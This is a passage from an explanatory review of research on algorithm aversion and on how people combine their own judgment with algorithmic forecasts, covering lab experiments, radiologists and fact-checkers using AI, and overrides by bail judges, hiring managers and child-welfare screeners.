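An employee might accept that an algorithm predicts better than her manager who will do well next year, and still feel that somebody should hear her out before she loses her job. Giving her a fair hearing and making accurate forecasts are separate problems, so solving one would not solve the other. Newman and colleagues recognise that respect could matter in this way but leave it to later research.

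The distinction also weakens one of Highhouse's examples. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, a 2003 case about race in admissions to the University of Michigan, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that the university's system was "a nonindividualized, mechanical one". Highhouse treats the court's preference for individual consideration as a misconception about how to select people well. It probably is a misconception about prediction, but a court may think that applicants have a right to individual consideration whether or not it improves the forecasts, and studies of accuracy can't refute that view.

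Patients also mix concerns about prediction with concerns about care. In interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 patients worried that AI could not offer empathy and care suited to them as individuals. They thought their own doctors better understood their circumstances, medical history and preferences. Medical history might improve a forecast of how long a transplant will last, but preferences usually won't. Preferences may still be an excellent reason to choose one treatment over another, and empathy is valuable even if it doesn't improve a forecast.

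This complicates Longoni's eighth study, in which resistance vanished when people chose for someone else. The result could reflect a belief that machines misjudge oneself in particular, or it could mean that people care more about receiving a doctor's attention themselves than about whether a stranger gets it. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to measure expected accuracy separately from how people want to be treated.

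### Tasks that seem subjective

Alternatively, the objection may concern the task more than the person. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann published *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* in 2019. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* cites their paper as evidence that people welcome an algorithm's advice, even in medicine, when the task is objective. A task seems objective when it depends on facts anyone could check, such as a blood sugar level, and subjective when it seems to call for taste or interpretation.

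This would help explain why Dietvorst's participants claimed to be better than the model at spotting exceptions among students but not in airline traffic. It is also a version of the recordability claim, since people may call a task subjective when they can't imagine what numbers would go into it. But how subjective a task seems is a poor guide to how well a formula will do it. Parole outcomes and university grades both seem to depend on character, and simple tallies have predicted both about as well as people have.

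*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, gives some reason to doubt that the nature of the task alone explains when people prefer AI. In a supplementary analysis, 13 coders rated 93 kinds of decision by how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. Those ratings did not significantly predict when people would prefer AI. "Logical" and "emotional" are not quite the same as "objective" and "subjective", but they are close enough that a strong effect of subjectivity should have appeared.

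Two other features of a decision did better: whether people saw AI as more capable than humans at it, and whether they thought it needed to be personalised. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they considered it more capable and saw no need for personalisation. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a finer breakdown, splitting the decisions at the median on each feature. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI:

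| | Less need for personalisation | More need for personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | –0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | –0.70 | –0.40 |

The top row supports the idea of uniqueness neglect, because people turn to humans when a decision feels personal, even where AI seems capable. The bottom row fits less well. If the wish for personal treatment always made people avoid machines, the worst score should be on the right, but it is on the left, even when the researchers remove eight outlying results. Perhaps people who already think a machine is bad at something don't need another reason to avoid it.

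The table compares kinds of decision, and those that call for personalisation differ from the rest in other ways. They probably include more medical decisions, where mistakes are frightening. Personalisation can also mean more than accuracy. In MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Lu, one of the researchers, describes a "psychological need to be recognized as a unique individual", which a machine could fail to meet even if its predictions were perfect.

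### The illusion of understanding the doctor

People often complain that an algorithm is a black box, meaning they can't see how it reaches its answers. They rarely say this about doctors, although few patients could describe how a radiologist reads a scan. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which people avoided medical AI both because it seemed hard to understand and because they overestimated how well they understood human doctors.

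*For patients to trust medical AI they need to understand it*, the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, explains that people don't understand how medical AI reaches its decisions but are under the illusion that they understand doctors much better. The problem seems fairly easy to reduce, at least in an experiment. *Understanding resistance to medical AI* (2021), the journal's summary of the work, reports that brief interventions aimed at people's sense of understanding made them more willing to use medical AI.

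*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes a 2022 paper in which Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues investigated where the illusion comes from. Participants considered a human or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in a scan or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. In all three cases, they said they understood the human's process better. Other participants first had to explain how the human or the algorithm would do the task, which tends to make people notice the gaps in their knowledge. The ratings of their understanding fell for both, but further for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

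Bonezzi attributes this to people projecting their own way of thinking onto other people more than onto machines. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, participants who read that non-experts find it easy to judge whether someone will reoffend felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. In the other, participants who thought about how they differed from a radiologist felt they understood the radiologist less. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect, presumably because they had never imagined that it thought as they did.

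Projection could easily lead people to believe that a human will notice what is unique about them. An applicant who knows that her night job explains her marks would take it into account if she were the admissions officer. She may therefore assume that the officer will too, though she would not expect this of a formula. The officer might in fact ignore the job or give it far too much weight. But Bonezzi's experiments, as Young reports them, measured how well people felt they understood a decision. They did not test whether people expected the human to notice unusual facts, so the link between projection and this belief is a guess.

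Experts' understanding is odd in that they often can't explain how they reach their predictions. Highhouse lists this poor insight among the standard findings about expert forecasters.

Young offers a simpler reason for trusting experts. Becoming a judge takes years and is highly competitive, so people may reasonably assume that a judge's methods are sound without feeling that they understand them. An algorithm could earn trust in the same way, through a record of good decisions. Pezzo and Beckstead's participants chose the machine when it had the better record, even though they learned nothing about how it reached its diagnoses, which suggests that this works.

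### A preference that may be fading

Most of these experiments took place before many people had used a chatbot. Even the 2025 meta-analysis on personalisation includes no article published after 2022. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. This preference shrank over time, especially when researchers asked about performance or competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which is consistent with the tiny gap among Newman's university employees.

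If people come to accept that machines are competent, the claim that humans predict better should lose support first, while the desire for respect or attention could last longer. Averages across studies can't confirm this because they combine many products and kinds of question, and they depend on which studies are included. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worse to robots than to plain algorithms, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that the preference for AI was stronger with robots.

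## 2015–2026: How people choose between and combine their own judgment and a machine's

People's opinions of a machine don't always predict what they do when a bonus depends on the forecast. From 2015 onwards, researchers ran many experiments in which participants either chose between a person's forecast and a model's, or saw the model's forecast and decided how far to adjust their own toward it. In most of these experiments, participants had no information that the model lacked, so if they favoured human judgment, private information could not justify it.

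### Choosing after seeing mistakes

In the first experiment in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to forecast business students' class rank on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants would earn $1 for each of ten forecasts within five points of the truth, and had to decide in advance whether to use their own forecasts or a model's for all ten. Before deciding, some saw results for 15 practice students, along with the model's forecasts, their own or both, while others had no practice.

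The model's forecasts missed by 22 points on average and the participants' by 27, so choosing the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts. But people who had watched the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. On a five-point scale, their confidence in it averaged about 2.6, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen it perform. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen.

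Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. They also found it in two experiments on airline traffic, where the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. Across all the experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's practice forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that could test the effect in this group, even they chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

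The participants forecasting student success held the human uniqueness belief about other people as well as themselves, so self-flattery can't fully explain it. Those who compared the model with a stranger rated the stranger better at detecting exceptions (3.91 out of 5, where 3 means no difference) and at finding underappreciated candidates (4.04).

The belief isn't needed to explain why people abandoned the model. In the airline experiments, participants claimed no advantage at detecting exceptions, but they were still less willing to use the model after seeing it err. They did think they were better at learning from mistakes (3.74 and 3.67 in the two experiments). Someone who expects a person to improve and a model to repeat its errors has a reason to switch to human judgment after the model makes a bad forecast. However, the ratings were exploratory, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not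 test whether they accounted for the choices.

Unrealistic expectations may also have contributed. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in the larger airline experiment expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model ranked six correctly, and participants ranked about two.

### One's own estimate or a stranger's

Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone the model's record. When participants chose between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88% bet on the model, compared with 66% when they chose between the model's estimate and their own. Confidence in the model was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but participants were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53).

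The gap between 88% and 66% therefore seems to come from how people see themselves rather than from distrust of machines. A belief that humans in general pick up context should have made participants more likely to choose the stranger's judgment too. An experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants who earned a bonus for forecasts within 20 points, an easier target than five, were more likely to choose their own forecasts over the model's. They had more confidence in their own forecasts than participants with other payment rules (3.20 against 2.67), but about the same confidence in the model.

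The two sets of experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In both, people who had not seen the model make mistakes were usually willing to use it or indifferent. Logg and colleagues note that later papers often cited *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, although its main finding is about how people respond after seeing an algorithm err.

### Hoping for a near-perfect forecast

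Some people choose the human forecast even while accepting that the model is better on average. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed that this happens because people have *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between being off by ten and off by twelve.

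Suppose a model always misses by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The person's average miss is 5, so the model is more accurate. But if dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error, average dissatisfaction is 2 with the model and (0 + 3.16) / 2 = 1.58 with the person. Someone with these preferences would choose the person without being mistaken about which is more accurate.

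Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to miss badly. Both options were models, so the belief that human judgment captures context machines miss can't explain that preference.

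In other experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti varied how unpredictable the outcome was. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as uncertainty rose, as anyone's would. Participants then became more likely to choose their own forecasts over the algorithm's, because they wrongly thought theirs were more likely to be perfect. This mistake might have come from faith in human insight or from ordinary overconfidence.

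The explanation doesn't fit every experiment. In the airline studies, participants on average thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among those who expected the model to be perfect more often than they would be, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing its mistakes put people off for some reason besides losing hope of a perfect forecast.

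People may also reject an algorithm because it misses their performance goal. Chicago Booth reports a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal and stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would outperform them. They treated human judgment as the default and asked whether the algorithm was good enough to replace it, but did not hold their own forecasts to the same standard.

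These preferences affect what people forecast as well as whom they choose. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 studies in which people tended to predict the single most likely outcome. In one example, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, most often 5, with an average of 3.2. A model built to minimise squared error would predict 3.2, but someone who wants to be exactly right would say 5. If that person changed the model's 3.2 to 5, it could look like an override based on special knowledge, when the person was only trying to be exactly right instead of minimising squared error.

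### Surveys without a bonus

People seem to have different preferences when they choose in the abstract. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries. Participants read ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, and chose whether a human or an algorithm should make the decision. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human.

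A short description of the human's expertise increased that majority by 3 percentage points, one of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11, and both together reduced it by 8. This suggests that some people had underestimated how much information the algorithm used, but most of the preference remained. The scenarios concerned who should decide, so people may also have wanted someone who could sympathise with them or take responsibility.

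Earlier preliminary results, reported in Sunstein and Reisch's *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), were much more favourable to algorithms. Participants were about equally divided between the human and the algorithm when they knew nothing about either. The difference may come from the samples or the seriousness of the scenarios. Either way, a percentage from one survey is a poor measure of how common the belief is.

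Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tried to separate a belief that algorithms are less able from a plain dislike of using them. In her model, people rely more on their general beliefs about ability when the quality of an answer is hard to judge. An aversion that appears for subjective questions but not for objective ones would therefore suggest beliefs about ability rather than dislike. Participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, after learning whether human economists or AI chatbots had written them. They didn't systematically favour the human answers, so the study found no aversion to explain. They also had little reason to consider context, because no answer concerned a particular person's circumstances.

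### Letting people adjust the forecast

Many people who reject a model outright will accept it if they can change its forecasts a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that being able to make changes left participants more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again. The size of the change they were allowed to make mattered little.

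People who expected to find contextual facts like a broken leg should object to a tight limit on their corrections, because such facts require large ones. The participants were insensitive to the limit, so they apparently wanted some control over the forecast, which is a different motive from thinking they could improve it.

### Measuring how far people move

When people can adjust, researchers usually measure deference by *weight on advice*:

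weight on advice = (final estimate – first estimate) / (advice – first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 152, the weight on advice is 9/20, or 0.45, because the estimate moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice. The measure is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it fully. Researchers often count values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

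Logg and colleagues used this measure to compare identical advice under different labels. In the photograph task, the advice of 163 pounds was almost exactly right, since the man weighed 164. The romance task asked participants to predict how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date. These were the average weights:

| Task | Advice labelled as human | Advice labelled as an algorithm's |
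|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of a song | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice even in matchmaking, which many people would consider a job for human intuition. Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist academics to predict this result. The academics expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 0.1 less.

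Participants still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 participants. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 for the single person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's, but people gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34.

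Logg and colleagues also compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public, who made forecasts at work less often. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017.

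The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from humans. They were less accurate than the public when the advice had the algorithm label and about as accurate when it had the human label. They may have thought they had inside knowledge about sanctions or Brexit, but nobody asked them about this. Since they also discounted human advice, confidence in their own judgment seems a better explanation than a special distrust of machines.

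The evidence that this hurt their accuracy rests on only three events. The advice for one of them was poor, giving a 12% chance of cyber sanctions, which a government imposed on 29 December 2016.

A low weight on advice is sometimes right. Someone who knows about a broken leg should ignore a model that doesn't include it. The average weight also doesn't show whether people know when to use the advice. A person who ignores the model in half the cases and adopts its forecast in the other half has an average weight of 0.5, the same as a person who always moves halfway toward the forecast. If the first person ignores the model only when she has good private information, she will be much more accurate than the second.

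### The same weight in every case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong investigated whether people vary their weights in this way. They suspected that people instead average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, which they call *naïve advice weighting*. This leads people to rely on the algorithm too little when they have no extra information and too much when they do.

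Suppose a shop manager is forecasting sales of two products. A model predicts 100 units of each. The manager underestimates normal sales, which she puts at 80 units for each product. She has also heard that the second product will appear on television, and she correctly expects the appearance to add 40 units. Her own forecasts are therefore 80 for the first product and 120 for the second. The model has no information about the broadcast.

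| | Product with no extra information | Product on television |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 80 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 90 | 110 |
| Model's forecast plus the effect of television | 100 | 140 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |

For the first product, she should have adopted the model's forecast, but averaging moves her only halfway to it. For the second, averaging lowers her forecast from 120 to 110, further from actual sales. Her average miss is 20 units, and any other constant weight would give the same result, because it would reduce the miss on one product by as much as it increased the miss on the other.

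She does better by starting from the model's forecast and adjusting it only for what the model lacks. This uses her knowledge of the broadcast but not her poor estimate of normal sales. In a real shop, she would also have to shrink the adjustment if her information was unreliable, as the bakery manager did.

In the first experiment by Balakrishnan and her co-authors, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

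The second experiment tested *feature transparency*, which means telling people what information the algorithm uses. Participants couldn't see how the algorithm combined its inputs, but they could work out whether the forecast already included what they knew. Feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%. In the third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, as in the table's fourth row, which reduced error by 34%.

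These results are encouraging for people who defend human judgment, because participants had something to contribute and could learn to contribute it more effectively. They also suggest that a general belief in human uniqueness is a poor guide to when to override a model. A manager who thinks she always adds something will adjust both forecasts instead of asking whether she knows a particular fact that the model lacks.

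### Counting the same evidence twice

Professionals can make poor use of a machine's prediction even when their own information is valuable. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists different combinations of AI predictions and contextual information that the AI didn't have. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not. Both results also appear in the paper's August 2026 revision.

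This is good evidence for part of the human uniqueness belief, because the radiologists had relevant context and used it to make more accurate judgments. It is weaker evidence that such context can't be recorded, since the researchers had it in a form they could give the radiologists. The improvement was also measured against radiologists without context, so it doesn't by itself show that radiologists with context would beat the AI.

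Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing effect of the AI predictions to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. The second error is called *correlation neglect*.

Suppose half the patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A patient gets a blood result that is three times as common among people with the disease as among those without it. This raises the odds of disease from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The doctor and the AI have both used only this blood result, so each arrives at 75%. The AI's prediction adds no information, and the doctor should stay at 75%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she triples the odds again, to 9:1, and becomes 90% sure.

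Now suppose the AI based its 75% on a scan instead, and the scan and the blood result are independent evidence. The two figures are the same as before, but the right answer is now 90%. To know how far to move her own estimate, the doctor needs both the AI's percentage and how much of its evidence she has already counted.

She might make both errors, treating the AI as independent but giving its evidence only half its proper weight. The odds would then be 3 × √3, or about 5.2 to 1, and she would be 84% sure. That is too high when the AI used the same blood result and too low when it used the scan. Giving the AI more weight would correct the second case but make the first worse.

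Correlation neglect resembles the human uniqueness belief, because a doctor who treats her evidence as entirely separate from the AI's is acting as though the AI had none of the facts she has. The belief could plausibly encourage this error, but the experiment didn't establish that radiologists who believed more strongly in human uniqueness made it more often.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Radiologists' own judgment is still useful for some cases, but they combine it poorly with the AI's prediction.

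### Too much confidence in one's own evidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied a different task, in which participants recruited online decided whether statements were true or false. An AI fact-checker estimated the probability that each statement was true. Its estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true.

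If a calibrated AI gives a probability of *x*, someone who always picks the answer it rates more likely will be right with probability *x* or 1 – *x*, whichever is larger. When the AI was confident, participants were right significantly less often than this, so they would have done better to copy it.

The researchers then investigated whether participants gave too little weight to the AI's predictions or too much to their own evidence. They used people's judgments with and without the predictions to estimate how strongly each source affected the final answer. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's predictions but too much to their own evidence.

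Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and the AI gives an 80% chance that a particular statement is false. A participant has an independent hunch that it is true, and such hunches are right 60% of the time. If she weighs both correctly, she will put the chance that the statement is false at 73%. If she gives the AI's evidence its full weight but treats her hunch as 90% reliable, she will overrule the AI and put the chance that the statement is true at 69%.

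According to the fact-checking paper, the radiologists, by contrast, underestimated the quality of the AI's information. A good track record for the AI might therefore persuade them, but the fact-checkers probably needed to see how often their own hunches were wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues used their first results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested five of them in a second stage. The best one let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probabilities. This was significantly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Hiding the probabilities from people made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the statements.

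A better formula for combining the AI's predictions with people's own assessments would not have added much accuracy either. The researchers estimated how accurate an ideal rule using both would be, and the best division of work was nearly as accurate.

The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model two years later, the best arrangement would still give people some statements to check, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. This result may not carry over to medicine, because lay people checking public statements have little of the context that a doctor gets from a patient. But where people contribute general knowledge and effort, a better model can quickly make their contribution unnecessary.

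### When useful context is not enough

The theoretical paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) sets out when showing people a machine's prediction helps. It divides the effect into the *marginal value* of the AI's information, which is how much it could improve the person's decisions if used perfectly, and a *behavioural penalty*, which is the loss from using it imperfectly. The prediction does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

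For example, suppose a manager's own forecasts have a mean squared error of 6, the AI's have an error of 5, and the best possible combination of the two would have an error of 4. The marginal value of the AI to her is 2, the difference between 6 and 4. If she counts shared evidence twice and this adds 3 to the best combination's error, her error is 7. She does worse with the AI than without it, and the company would do best to use the AI alone, even though she has private information that could improve on the AI's forecasts.

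How large the penalty becomes depends partly on *information overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Assuming that people neglect this overlap, Amin and colleagues work out what happens as the AI improves:

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
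| High | Person alone | Person alone, then AI alone | AI alone |

When the person's information overlaps little with the AI's, the person gains a lot from the AI and counts little of the evidence twice. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI mostly repeats what the person already knows, so its prediction does more harm than good until the AI improves. With high overlap, assistance is never the best option.

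In all three rows, the AI eventually does better alone, assuming people never get better at using it. The model also treats the overlap as roughly constant as AI improves, on the assumption that the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources. Giving the AI a new source, such as a doctor's notes, could change both the overlap and how much private information the doctor has left.

The demand experiments give some reason to think people can improve. Participants' predictions became more accurate when Balakrishnan and her co-authors told them which facts the algorithm used. The same information should help a doctor avoid counting a blood result twice.

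## 2018–2026: Overrides in courts, hiring and public services

A shop manager who changes a sales forecast finds out within weeks whether she was right, but a judge who overrules an algorithm and keeps a defendant in jail may never find out, because no one can observe whether the defendant would have missed a court date if released. In recent years researchers have found ways to evaluate such overrides, using records from courts, companies and public agencies. In many of these places, people had information the model lacked.

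### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call this difficulty the *selective labels problem*, because the decision itself determines whose outcomes anyone observes.

Suppose a judge sees 120 defendants, of whom an algorithm would release 100. The judge also releases 100, but she detains 10 people the algorithm would release and releases 10 it would detain. Of the 90 people both release, 9 miss court or get arrested again. So do 3 of the 10 only she releases, which gives her a misconduct rate of 12%. The algorithm's rate could be anything from 9% to 19%, depending on how the 10 people only it would release would have behaved.

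A judge with good private information detains people who are riskier than their risk scores suggest. Researchers who assume that those 10 would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores therefore rule out the skill they want to measure.

Random assignment offers a better solution. If a rota assigns cases to judges, all the judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose a colleague releases all 100 of the defendants whom the algorithm would release, and 11 of them misbehave. About 11 of the first judge's 100 would probably have misbehaved too if she had released them all. Of those she did release, 9 misbehaved, which leaves about 2 among the 10 she detained. The algorithm's rate would therefore have been about 11%, slightly better than her 12%.

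Often no judge releases everyone in a group, so researchers estimate the misconduct rate at full release by extending the trend across judges. The first judge released 90% of this group, and 10% of those she released misbehaved. If a stricter judge released 80% and 9% of those misbehaved, a straight line through the two points gives an estimate of 11% at full release.

The comparison also has to hold the number of releases constant. A lenient judge releases riskier defendants, so she will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if she is just as good at predicting it.

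### Bail judges against their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Because the judges worked rotating shifts, people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

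The city's algorithm added up points for things like age, previous arrests and pending charges, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16% of defendants. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, so accuracy is a fairer test of their decisions than of decisions by people who also have to weigh mercy or punishment.

Each judge received a report with the risk scores and several facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and whether staff had noted signs of mental illness. The judges usually decided from this report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The study measures how well they used extra written facts, and provides little evidence about what a judge might learn from a long conversation.

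The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had higher rates of defendant misconduct than the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than even a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97%.

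The lottery result implies, oddly, that the defendants judges jailed were less risky than those they released. Judges released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released. But the 14.7% could easily be two points too low, and at 16.7% the jailed defendants would have been the riskier group, at about 21%.

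The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. The judges might have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, but 91% still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, 95% did worse. These estimates depended on random assignment, without which the same records would have been consistent with any figure from 0% to 98%.

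### What the better judges knew

The remaining judges, an estimated 10%, beat the algorithm, but the data were too noisy to identify them reliably. To study the differences, Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and everyone else as high-skill. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who were probably worse than the algorithm. Its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

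Luck doesn't seem to explain the gap. After the researchers allowed for statistical noise, judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated 0.64 with their performance in the second half. Years of experience, political affiliation, a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm didn't predict skill. Police work was the only background that did, and judges who had done it were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

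The two groups gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. The researchers tested this by building models that imitated each group's decisions from those facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, and the two models had almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, whereas the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The researchers had sorted the judges by results, so one group would have done better in any case, but the similarity of the models suggests that the difference came from how judges used information that the algorithm did not use.

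The reports contained some of that information. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

These habits account for very little of the better judges' advantage. When the researchers added the extra facts to their model of the better judges, its misconduct rate was within about 0.1 points of the algorithm's, while the judges' own rate was 1.5 points better. The judges may have read the reports more subtly than the researchers' coding allowed. They worked mostly from written reports, so their advantage doesn't show that they saw something nobody could have recorded.

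Some of the better judges' success may also have come from changing what defendants did after release, not only from predicting it. These judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. Both may keep defendants out of trouble. The weaker judges relied more on cash bail, which requires a guess about what a defendant can afford.

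In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. This fits the court records, but the sample is small and the answers are self-reported.

The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants was about 6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. At its lowest, it was down about 12 points, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges' rate hardly changed. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

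### Managers who hire against a test

Hiring has the same problem of missing outcomes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred after reading résumés and holding interviews.

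The firms wanted workers who would stay, since half of those who left had done so within 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues found that introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. They then looked at whether managers improved on the test by making exceptions, which meant hiring someone over an applicant with a better score.

Suppose four green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. She has chosen one yellow applicant over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have produced the maximum of eight, so her exception rate is 3/8, or 38%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

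Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rates were one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time. This result is an average, like the overall record of a clinician's overrides, so some of the exceptions may still have been good ones.

To test the exceptions more directly, Hoffman and colleagues studied applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds was clearer. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer.

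The firms' records didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because every green applicant had turned the job down. But the pattern held in rounds with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for better work, but the researchers found no sign of higher output per hour in the six firms that measured it.

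These results show that exceptions tended to be bad for the firms, but they don't show why managers made them. Some managers may have trusted an impression from an interview, while others may have favoured people who shared their interests.

### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

Overrides were much more useful in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss some of the highest-scoring cases.

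The county later discovered that a software fault had entered zeros for some of the data used to calculate the scores. Most scores were still about right, but some were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

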